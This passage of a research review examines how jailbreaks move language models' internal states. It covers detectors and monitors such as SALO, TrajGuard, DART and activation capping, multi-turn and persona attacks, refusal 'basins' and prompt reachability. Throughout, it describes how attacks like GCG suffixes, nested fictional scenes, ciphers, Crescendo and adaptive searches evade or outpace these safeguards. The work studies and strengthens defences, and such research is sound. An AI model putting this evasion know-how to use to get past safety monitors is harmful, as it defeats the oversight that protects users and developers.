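On Llama, most of SALO's improvement over the linear probe doesn't depend on how states follow one another. Hu and colleagues tested a version whose filters processed each state alone, without neighbouring tokens or layers. It caught 80.0% of GCG prompts, about five percentage points fewer than the full detector, and did slightly better on plain harmful requests. Keeping the strongest response seems to matter more. When they averaged the responses instead, the detector caught 75.4% of GCG prompts and no AutoDAN prompts.

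A simple projection onto a harmful-minus-harmless direction at the last position caught almost no GCG prompts. But at the same threshold it caught only 13.3% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50.4% on Qwen, so the near-zero result is weaker evidence about suffixes than it seems.

Finally, they ran an adaptive attack on Qwen with 70 requests, searching for suffixes that would both evade SALO and get an answer. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but attack success also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%. Only one harmful answer went undetected, the same number as with ordinary GCG. Suffixes that evaded detection tended to garble the request until the model could no longer interpret it. This is encouraging, although the search prioritised evasion over getting an answer and may not be the strongest attack available. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm, so a request in a code the model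 can't decode may produce no signal to detect.

### Replies that drift towards harm

A prompt's states are fixed once the model has processed it, but the model adds a new set with every token it writes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, followed these states through jailbroken replies. They first ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions and recorded the centre and spread of each group of states. They then scored each state $h_t$ in a reply by

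$$r_t = d_B(h_t) - d_M(h_t)$$

where $d_B$ is its distance from the harmless group and $d_M$ its distance from the harmful one. These are Mahalanobis distances, which count distance in units of a group's own spread. Suppose a state were a single number, the harmless group were centred on 0 and the harmful group on 6, and each had a standard deviation of 2. A state of 1 would be 0.5 units from the harmless centre and 2.5 from the harmful one, for a score of −2. A state of 5 would score 2.

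At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's internal states often overlapped with the harmless group, but they moved towards the harmful group as the model wrote its reply. This shift began almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2 7B. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to Llama-2's robustness.

This drift looks like a crossing during the reply, but in the opposite direction to the one in the third premise. The harmful group consists of states from harmful instructions, which safety-trained models usually refuse. On the boundary-crossing account, a jailbreak moves the state out of that region, but here the state moves into it during the jailbroken reply. Both can be true if the drift reflects what the model has written so far rather than whether it is about to refuse. Chua and colleagues similarly found that states in a reply could indicate harm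 when the states in the prompt did not. The average curves compare jailbroken replies only with harmless ones, so they don't show whether failed attempts drift too.

### The judge behind the 95%

TrajGuard uses this score as a defence. When a smoothed version of the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply and uses the same model, with separate instructions, to classify the text so far as harmful or not. If the text is harmful, the system ends the reply. Otherwise, it resets the score to its starting value and continues the reply.

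TrajGuard reduced the attack success rate, averaged over 12 attacks, from 52% to 2% in Llama-2 7B, from 57% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% in Mistral 7B and from 75% to 5% in Vicuna-7B. Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95%, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier that here read only the prompts, did nearly as well, with attack success rates of 7% to 9%. But with Vicuna, it increased the false-alarm rate on XSTest by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for TrajGuard.

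Without the judge, the trajectory monitor increased false alarms on harmless prompts by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. When the judge instead worked without the monitor and checked the reply every 40 tokens, the increase in false alarms stayed at 1.0 point, but the average delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The judge may therefore provide most of the accuracy, while the monitor mostly saves time. The researchers report no attack success rates for either reduced version, so it is unknown how much of the 95% comes from the trajectory.

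The monitor appears to detect some attacks that the default judge then lets through. Replacing that judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on examples of two difficult attacks reduced the success rate of nested fictional scenes on Vicuna from 16% to 0%, and of requests written in cipher from 13% to 7%. The judge runs only after the monitor raises an alarm, so the monitor must have flagged the attacks that the new judge stopped.

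The system typically intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 tokens on nested fictional scenes. By then, a reply may already contain something useful. Liu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks.

### Equal success, different paths

Attack success rates record only how a reply ends. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried to recover the path from the logits, the scores that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. At each step $t$ they computed

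$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where $\mu_{\text{cmp}}$ is the average score of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ that of words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". The model computes these scores from its final-layer state, so $S_t$ is a reading of that state, though a crude one.

They tested three attacks on four models, using 60 harmful requests for each combination. For the successful attacks, they measured $S_t$ just before the reply and its average during the reply. They rescaled both values so that 0 was the average for all harmful requests under the same attack and 1 was the average for harmless requests in the same format.

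DeepInception, the nested-scene attack, succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama, the successful attacks scored 0.35 before the reply and 0.84 during it, so the replies looked much like those to harmless requests. On Qwen, they scored 0.14 before the reply and 0.31 during it. If each model's two scores are plotted as a point, the points are 0.57 apart (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.03), so the models do differ, but the size of the difference is imprecisely measured.

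The paper's most striking pair is DeepInception on Llama and GCG on Mistral, which have similar success rates (55.0% and 56.7%) but are 1.01 apart on the scale. Part of that distance arises because the scale is reversed for GCG on Mistral, where harmless requests with a suffix leaned further towards refusal during the reply than harmful ones did.

The model's internal states also shifted towards refusal during the reply more often in failed attacks than in successful ones. In 40.0% of failed attacks, they started out leaning towards compliance but leaned towards refusal on average during the reply, compared with 7.7% of successful attacks.

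Before the reply, the average harmful request scored on the compliance side of zero in all 12 combinations of model and attack, including two in which 95% of attacks failed, so zero on this scale is not the model's refusal boundary. As expected, $S_t$ tended to be lower when the internal state had a larger projection onto a refusal direction in 10 of the 12 combinations, and both exceptions were on Qwen.

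The timing also predicts success less well than the pooled results suggest. Park and colleagues measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Across all the attacks, the first step at which refusal words dominated had an AUROC of 0.784, against 0.748 for searching the reply for refusal phrases. The average AUROC within each combination of model and attack was 0.679 for the timing and 0.702 for the phrase search. The timing's pooled advantage over the phrase search comes largely from differences between models and attacks.

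The researchers also tested a rule that replaced a reply with a refusal if refusal words hadn't dominated at any of the first five tokens. This lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any model. They report no false alarms on plain harmless requests, which is surprising because the rule stops replies that show no sign of refusal. On harmless requests written in an attack's format, the rule stopped 46.0% of replies. A version that also required a warning sign before the reply reduced this to 12.6%.

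### Is the outcome settled before the reply?

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, a linear probe on the last state of the prompt predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. This suggests that jailbroken states do not cross the boundary only during the reply. The 300 examples were 50 requests repeated under six conditions, five of them based on personality traits, so the probe may partly have learned which requests tend to succeed. Still, its AUROC is far above the 0.680 that Park and colleagues obtained from the logits of a few dozen words at the same position. A likely reason is that the state contains more information about the coming reply than those logits do, although the two studies also used different attacks.

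Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering. *First Token Matters* (2026) translated the states at each layer of one such model into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In the late layers, openings such as "Okay" rose towards the top of the ranking after harmful requests, whether or not the final answer was harmful. A state that favours "Okay" may therefore mean only that the model is about to start reasoning.

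*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* applied its refusal probe throughout the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the refusal score dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models it barely dropped there, and sometimes rose. This is the clearest case of a late move towards compliance, although it occurs on harmful requests in general, not just jailbreaks. The drop might also partly reflect the template tokens at that point rather than a move towards compliance.

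Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how likely a refusal is at each stage of a chain of thought from the model's behaviour, so they did not have to assume that a probe's boundary is in the right place. They cut the chain after each sentence, let the model complete the rest ten times from every cut, and scored the answers. They used prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes.

### Conversations that stay in a benign region

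Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers. They ran five Crescendo conversations by hand against the standard Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that redirects internal states on harmful content so that the model can't continue.

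The researchers kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many turns came before it, so any difference in the model's internal states had to come from the context. A small neural network, trained on single-turn examples, classified the state at each token of the reply as harmful or benign. The share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as the researchers included more of the conversation, and the largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn. With the full conversation, the replies lay closer to the benign examples in both models.

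Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content consistently raised the share classified as harmful. Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference, so the division into turns seems to matter much less than the content. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the share in some conversations but had little effect in others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single Crescendo message contains enough explicit harm to trigger a refusal, so the model's states stay in a benign region throughout. This would help explain why circuit breakers offered little protection against it. In automated tests, Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model and 64.2% against the standard one, whereas circuit breakers had earlier reduced the average success rate of unseen single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

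The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only five conversations, and the researchers note that their classifier may have picked up some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness. They also measured the model's internal states on existing replies, which doesn't show why the model agreed to write them.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to find the reverse. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, mostly in the middle and late layers. Husieva and Alvarez tested three models with three automated attacks, including Crescendo, and read the internal states at the last token of each user message instead of in the reply. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness.

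The two results are compatible. Suppose a detector trained on single prompts flags any harmfulness score above 5. At the first turn, harmful and harmless conversations both score 1. At the last turn, harmful ones score 4 and harmless ones score 1. A classifier fitted to the last turn would separate them, but the single-prompt detector would flag neither. Better separation therefore doesn't show that a state has crossed the single-prompt detector's boundary, or that the model treats the conversation as harmful. The separation may also improve just because later messages are more explicit.

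The harmfulness directions also differed between attacks. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's were closer to orthogonal to the others. A direction from one attack usually worked less well on another. Directions that separated successful from failed attacks were only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions.

A fixed direction may not keep the same meaning throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start can later be represented as non-factual, and the reverse. These changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points. If the representation of harmfulness changes in the same way, a change in a probe's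 reading could mean that the state has moved or that the direction now represents something else.

### Small shifts that add up

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how far each new message moves an agent's state. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by using a browser or a database. Their defence, DART, projects each shift onto a direction $u$ associated with unsafe behaviour and adds up the results. Writing $h_0$ for the state before any messages,

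$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} (h_{i+1} - h_i) \cdot u = (h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u$$

If the readings along $u$ are 0, 1, 2 and 3.5, the shifts are 1, 1 and 1.5. No single shift exceeds a threshold of 3, but their total of 3.5 does. The intermediate readings cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the first and last states. An agent that jumped straight from 0 to 3.5 would get the same final score, so DART's alarm depends more on where the state ends up than on how it got there. The separate shifts still help identify which message contributed most.

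Ordinary activity also moves the state along $u$. Without a correction for this, the monitor caught only 7% to 40% of attacks in ASEval, a test that hides harmful instructions in otherwise normal tasks. After Wang and colleagues removed from $u$ the average harmless shift and the main directions along which harmless shifts vary, the monitor caught 60% to 85%, with no increase in false alarms. The removed directions mostly reflected task progress, whether the latest text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was, so much of the original movement along $u$ was unrelated to safety.

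When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder to the context and lets the agent continue. Across six models, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 52% on ASEval. On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the attack, it fell from 84% to 25%, and the agents refused 8% more of the harmless tasks. DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so those that succeeded did so despite the reminder.

### Drift away from the Assistant

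Conversations can also change which character a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They subtracted the average internal state in these replies from the average in ordinary replies. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, indicates how close it is to its usual persona as a helpful AI assistant.

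They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user. During coding and writing help, the models stayed close to the Assistant. During therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted away from it, even though the user made no attempt to jailbreak them.

The model's position along the axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on where the model was before, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far. A description of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one example, a persona jailbreak moved a model far from the Assistant, but ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. Lu and colleagues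 describe this as an attractor, which is a stronger claim that needs to be tested separately.

When the first turn assigned a role and the second made a harmful request, the model's distance from the Assistant after the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers. Playing an angel or a demon put the model about equally far from the Assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis therefore can't be the refusal boundary, because states at the same position on it can lead to different behaviour.

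Lu and colleagues used the axis for a defence called activation capping, which stops the state from moving too far from the Assistant. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ for the lowest allowed projection, each selected layer replaces the state $h$ with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 3$, the state $(4, 2)$ has a projection of 4, so it stays the same. The state $(1, 1)$ has a projection of 1.4, which is 1.6 too low, so the formula adds $1.6v$ and gives $(1.96, 2.28)$, with a projection of exactly 3. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does not change states that are already within the normal range.

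Persona jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those starting rates, roughly 26% to 35% of the answers would still be harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the cap based on results from these same tests, so the trade-off would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

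Most of the improvement from steering models towards the Assistant came from harmless answers that redirected the user. Refusals increased only slightly in some models. A defence can therefore prevent harm without moving the state back across the refusal boundary.

Later work qualifies both the axis and the finding that coding keeps models stable. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true direction for the Assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially in long coding sessions. It looks mainly at how the models write and describe themselves, which may not be the same kind of drift. A short message restating the intended persona largely restored it, but compacting the conversation history did not.

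### Once, never or only in the reply

When a suffix attack targets a model that replies immediately, the state at the end of the prompt can fairly be described as crossing the refusal boundary once. The suffix doesn't change the states at the request's tokens, so this description applies only to that final position.

In a gradual jailbreak conversation, the model's internal state may never cross its own refusal boundary. If the model is likely to answer every message, its state is on the complying side at the end of every turn. A researcher would find a crossing only by comparing the last turn with a plain request for the same content, which the user never sent. That crossing is a difference between two prompts rather than a movement across the boundary during the conversation.

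The evidence that internal states cross the refusal boundary only during the reply is weak for models without reasoning. The drift reported in TrajGuard is towards harmful instructions, and most of the switches that Park and colleagues measured were towards refusal. The evidence is better for reasoning models, because their chain of thought can change the outcome and the refusal score sometimes falls just before the answer.

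The third premise therefore holds as a claim about where many successful jailbreaks leave the last state of the prompt, relative to a plain request. PAIR prompts on Llama are an exception, because they kept the refusal signal active. The premise is wrong for some attacks, and untested for most, as a claim about a path with one crossing. This failure helps defenders, because they can still detect a jailbreak from the states it leaves unmoved, such as those just after a harmful word.

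## Whether refusal is a basin that states fall back into

Some researchers describe refusal as a basin that a jailbreak has to force the model out of, much as Lu and colleagues described the usual assistant persona as an attractor. This is a stronger claim than saying that refusing states lie on one side of a boundary, because it implies that the model's own computation should bring a state back into the basin after a small disturbance.

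### A boundary without a basin

Let $F$ be a rule that turns each state into the next one, and let $F^n$ be the result of applying it $n$ times. An attractor $A$ is a set of states that the rule never leaves and that nearby states approach. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states that end up there:

$$B(A) = \{\, x : \mathrm{dist}(F^n(x), A) \to 0 \text{ as } n \to \infty \,\}$$

A state lies on the edge between two basins if some states arbitrarily close to it end up at one attractor and some at the other.

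Suppose a model's state is a single number and the model refuses whenever the number is positive. Under each rule below, a state of 3 stays at 3 if nobody disturbs it. A researcher then moves the state to 1 or to −1 and lets the rule run.

| Rule | After a move to 1 | After a move to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Go halfway to 3 if positive, halfway to −3 if negative | 2, 2.5, 2.75 | −2, −2.5, −2.75 |
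| Go to 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

The boundary between refusing and complying is at 0 in all three cases. If states stay put, there is no basin, because nothing pulls a disturbed state back. The halfway rule creates two basins with an edge at 0. If every state goes to 3, there is one basin and no edge, so no disturbance has a lasting effect. To find a basin with an edge, a researcher therefore needs to test disturbances of several sizes and see whether the small ones fade and the large ones last.

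### What plays the role of time

In a language model, the steps could be layers. But each layer applies a different rule and the sequence ends after a few dozen layers, so a researcher can only test whether a disturbance shrinks across those layers.

Each generated token could also count as a step. The same network then runs at every step, but its next state depends on all the earlier text, not just the latest vector. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly process their own output, warns that this dependence makes claims about basins more fragile. Earlier text also stays in the context, so once a model has written "I'm sorry", those words make a refusal more likely even if nothing pulls its internal states back.

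Diffusion language models come closest to the definition, because they estimate the same positions again and again in a series of denoising steps.

Whichever steps a researcher chooses, the test is to disturb the state briefly, let the model continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. Random disturbances of the same size serve as a control. Directional ablation is not such a test, because Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and position, so the state could not recover.

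### Energy in diffusion language models

The most detailed basin account of refusal comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. The models they study start from a reply made of blanks, estimate word probabilities for all the blanks at once, fill one in and repeat. The researchers define a safety energy gap as the log-odds that the finished reply will be safe rather than harmful. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, so they measure a substitute:

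$$\Delta E = \sum_{i \in M} \log \frac{P_{\text{ref},i}}{P_{\text{comp},i}}$$

Here $M$ is the set of remaining blanks, $P_{\text{ref},i}$ is the total probability of 36 refusal tokens such as "sorry" at blank $i$, and $P_{\text{comp},i}$ is the total probability of 32 compliance tokens such as "sure". Suppose two blanks remain, with refusal and compliance probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 at the first and 0.1 and 0.4 at the second. Their terms are 0.69 and −1.39, which add up to a gap of about −0.69. A positive gap counts as the safe basin, a negative gap as the harmful basin, and zero as the edge. The "energy barrier" is the lowest value the gap reaches in a run without an attack.

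The measured energy is thus a comparison between two word lists. In LLaDA-8B, one of the models tested, the gap is also positive on harmless prompts, at 0.51 to 1.10 per blank depending on the length of the reply. Bach and colleagues count harmless answers as part of the safe basin, but a positive gap on these prompts means that zero is not the boundary between refusing and answering. The result also depends on which words are listed. LLaDA-8B refused 73% of harmful requests in Chinese, but with English word lists, the share that the detector caught fell from 78% to 6% because the refusals used words that were not on the lists.

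The researchers also prove that moving the gap from $\delta$ to $-\delta$ requires a minimum amount of "kinetic energy", which measures how fast the word probabilities change. The minimum grows with $\delta^2$ and is larger when the crossing takes less time. It would exist even if there were no basin and states stayed wherever someone put them, because moving the gap from 3 to −3 still means changing it by 6.

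Three signals for detecting attacks follow from this account:

- the ratio of refusal to compliance words before the model fills any blank
- how fast the scores for the whole vocabulary turn away from their starting values
- how fast the gap falls during the first quarter of the process

The starting ratio separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, but it did no better than chance on attacks that put ready-made text into the reply. The speed signals detected most of these attacks, and the three signals together had an AUROC of at least 0.83 for every attack reported on the two main models. But with false alarms limited to 10%, the detector caught between 10% and 96% of attack prompts, depending on the attack and model. Bach and colleagues varied known attacks but did not test an attack optimised against the detector.

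Their most relevant result for the basin question comes from an attack that contaminates the partial reply once and then lets the model continue. The average gap partly recovered when the contamination came at the first step, but not when it came a few steps later. This resembles a basin with an edge, but the later contamination was also a larger disturbance because it left more harmful text in the reply. An average over 400 prompts also can't show whether every prompt recovered halfway or half of them recovered fully.

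Bach and colleagues state that only part of their account transfers to other kinds of model. The starting ratio corresponds to the first-token probabilities in an ordinary chat model, but the speed signals have no counterpart there, because an ordinary model writes each token once and never estimates that position again.

### Barriers inferred from success rates

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, borrows a model from physics in which random thermal motion occasionally carries a particle out of a trap. Biroli applies it to jailbreaks that rely on repetition, altering a refused prompt at random many times and sampling replies. The probability that a reply to variation $a$ of prompt $b$ is unsafe is

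$$p_{b,a} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

where $\alpha_b$ is a barrier belonging to the prompt, $\eta_{b,a}$ is a barrier belonging to the variation, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. With barriers of 2 and 1, the probability is 5.0% at a temperature of 1 and 8.2% at a temperature of 2. If temperature acted on both barriers, it would rise to 22.3%.

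Biroli assumes a shape for the distribution of each barrier, which leaves five numbers to fit per model. This fit matched the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a fit with 800 parameters. After fitting on up to 100 variations per prompt, Biroli predicted the share of prompts that would still be unbroken after as many as 10,000 variations. In two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for an earlier formula. Predictions for new temperatures were several times more accurate when temperature acted only on $\eta$.

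The fitted barriers depend heavily on how the judge labels replies. In a human check, only 14% of the smaller Qwen model's replies that the main judge had flagged as unsafe were harmful. Stricter labels gave higher barriers but predicted results for large numbers of variations at least as well.

Good predictions of success rates are not evidence of basins. The formula requires only that each attempt has some probability of success and that these probabilities vary in a certain way, so any mechanism with the same variation would produce the same curves.

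Biroli also measures internal states. In Qwen2.5-3B, safe and unsafe replies form two groups along a fitted direction, which the paper plots as two valleys of "free energy". A valley in this plot is just a place where many replies fall, and any histogram with two peaks shows two valleys when turned upside down. Pushing states along the direction throughout the prompt and reply changed the rate of flagged replies from 6.1% to as little as 1.9% or as much as 25.1%, while random pushes of the same size had little effect, so the direction does affect how often replies are flagged. When Biroli pushed states only during the prompt, the rate still ranged from 4.2% to 12.0%. But the model could still read the altered prompt states as it wrote, and Biroli measured only the rate of flagged replies, not whether the states moved back, so the experiment doesn't test for a basin.

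### A disturb-and-observe test on hallucination

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, ran a test that would suit this question, but on hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, rather than on refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model sometimes correctly continued a sentence about the capital of Myanmar with Naypyidaw and sometimes continued it with Yangon. Akarlar copied the state at one layer and one token from a run with one outcome into a run with the other, then let the model continue.

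Copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct run led to a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the best layer. Copying a state from a correct run into a hallucinated run corrected it in at most 33.3% of trials. The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The results are too noisy to establish this. Each figure for a single layer comes from 24 trials, and the same intervention at layer 20 gave a corruption rate of 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in another. Correction rates at that layer varied from 12.5% to 29.2%. Akarlar reports that the correction rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the intervention lasted four tokens instead of one, but that increase is barely larger than the variation between repeats.

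The corruption test also lacks a control. Only 10.4% of replies were correct when Akarlar resampled prompts without intervening, so a correct run might often fail after any disturbance, even one that copies in a state from another correct run.

### Partial tests on refusal in chat models

Nobody seems to have published the full test on refusal in an ordinary chat model. Some evidence suggests that disturbances in general fade. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector was injected into the residual stream, the state became more similar to its undisturbed counterpart over later layers. Similarity could increase without any correction, because state vectors tend to lengthen, so a fixed disturbance makes up a smaller share of the state. But the component along the injected direction also decayed, which is better evidence that the model counteracts the disturbance.

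*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on refusal. The researchers gradually rotated a state without changing its length, passed each version through several layers, and measured how much the output changed. A "basin" is a region where the output changes little compared with its surroundings. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they often found two basins along the refusal direction. One contained the states from a refusal to explain how to poison someone, and the other contained those from an answer about why the sky is blue.

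They then pushed the state at the first token of the reply about the sky into the refusing region. The model refused, and its states at later tokens tended to stay in that region without further pushing. Those states may have stayed there only because the model had begun to write a refusal. The demonstration also uses only two requests, and it shows a state crossing into the refusing region rather than returning to a region it had left.

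Their definition of a basin is also weaker than the mathematical one. Two states 0.1 apart could end up 0.2 apart and still count as lying in a basin if they would have ended up 0.8 apart elsewhere. For states to return to an attractor, the distance has to shrink.

The regions contain some useful information about behaviour. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, they adjusted each push so that the state landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring region. On a new source of text, this left 6.6% of tokens non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed push. They did not run a comparable test for refusal.

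Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, copied states between runs in both directions, as Akarlar did. They asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying the state at one position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer every time. Copying one position the other way never produced an explicit refusal, but copying three positions produced refusals 84% of the time. When the instruction was to give the wrong answer instead of refusing, copying one position worked in both directions. They found a similar asymmetry for refusals of harmful prompts.

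If we interpret these results as Akarlar interprets hallucination, answering would be the deep basin and refusal the shallow one. But the results can be explained without basins, because a refusal may depend on information at several positions, and copying one state leaves the others unchanged. Also, the refusals in the main experiment result from an instruction, and earlier studies suggest that such refusals work differently from refusals of harmful requests.

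In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, while it rewrote its chain of thought. This reversed 94% of refusals. When they stopped steering but kept the new chain of thought, 48% of the effect remained. The loss of the rest looks like a partial return to refusal. But the model computes its states afresh from the text, so the harmful request could have brought refusal back without any pull from nearby refusing states.

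*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that adding the model's own refusing state during the early part of jailbroken replies restored refusal in about three quarters of them. Because this was a sustained intervention, it doesn't show that the model returns to refusal on its own.

### Which basins are measurements

Finlayson and colleagues measured low-expansion regions, which show relative compression but not whether states return after a disturbance. Experiments on diffusion models did measure a partial return, but in word probabilities rather than internal states, and they did not control for the size of the disturbance. Biroli's traps are an analogy rather than a measurement, though the analogy predicts success rates well.

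Other uses of the term involve no return. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps prompts by how far the model's replies deviate from safe behaviour and calls any connected region where this deviation exceeds a threshold an "attraction basin". In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a series of random numbers whose average switched from 300 to 700, and the model's predictions moved from one "attractor" to the other. The model was responding to new evidence rather than recovering from a disturbance.

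The boundary-crossing account can hold whether or not refusal is a basin. The model usually processes a jailbreak prompt from the start, so the refusing state that the plain request would have produced never occurs in that run. A refusal basin could help a model return to refusing after a disturbance during a run, such as brief steering or a few harmful words forced into its reply, but it wouldn't protect against a prompt whose states start out on the complying side.

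## Which internal states a prompt can reach

Much of the evidence about refusal directions, boundaries and basins comes from experiments that edit a model's internal states. Most jailbreakers can only write prompts, so how far this evidence applies to jailbreaks depends on which internal states are reachable, meaning that an actual prompt can produce them.

### Prompts as control inputs

Control theory studies how far an input can drive a system. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models, with the prompt as the input, and asked whether a hostile user could steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". They considered only meaningful text and defined a meaning as a set of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent. They concluded that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. They also suggested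 that developers could design token sampling to keep the model out of undesirable regions, much as path-planning software keeps a robot away from obstacles.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful text, which let them study the meaningless strings that automated searches often find. For a starting text $x_0$ and prompts $u$ of at most $k$ tokens, they defined the reachable set of outputs as

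$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model continue } x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" searched for short prompts that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most probable next one. In three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of ten tokens or fewer did this over 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had originally considered most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make even some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

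These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that would produce the output. Upper bounds have to come from theory, and Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single attention head. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, still divides the evidence into lower bounds from searches and upper bounds from theory.

The results concern single output tokens, and a model that begins with "Sure" may still not give a useful answer. They also don't establish which internal states a prompt can reach. Many different states can make the same token the most probable, so a prompt can produce that token without reaching any particular one of them.

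### Reaching a target within a margin

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) later found less control when users give ordinary instructions instead of searching for strings. In *GenCtrl*, they asked three small models for stories with a given formality, scored from 0 to 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range from at least 90% of starting contexts, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Without examples, none could. Reaching every value is also easier than producing the requested one. After a single request without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

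Prompts are discrete, so the outputs they reach form at most a countable set, which means they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A formality score can take any value in a continuous range, and a countable set misses almost all of those values. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a value as reached if some output comes within a chosen margin of it.

They also calculate how many random prompts a researcher must try to find every kind of output that occurs with probability $p$ or more. For $N$ kinds of output and a permitted error probability $\delta$, the number is

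$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With two kinds, safe and unsafe, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, this gives 368 prompts. If all 368 get safe replies, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts drawn the same way get unsafe replies. This is little protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. The researchers note that their guarantees do not carry over to a different distribution of inputs.

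### Why a steered state almost never matches a prompt

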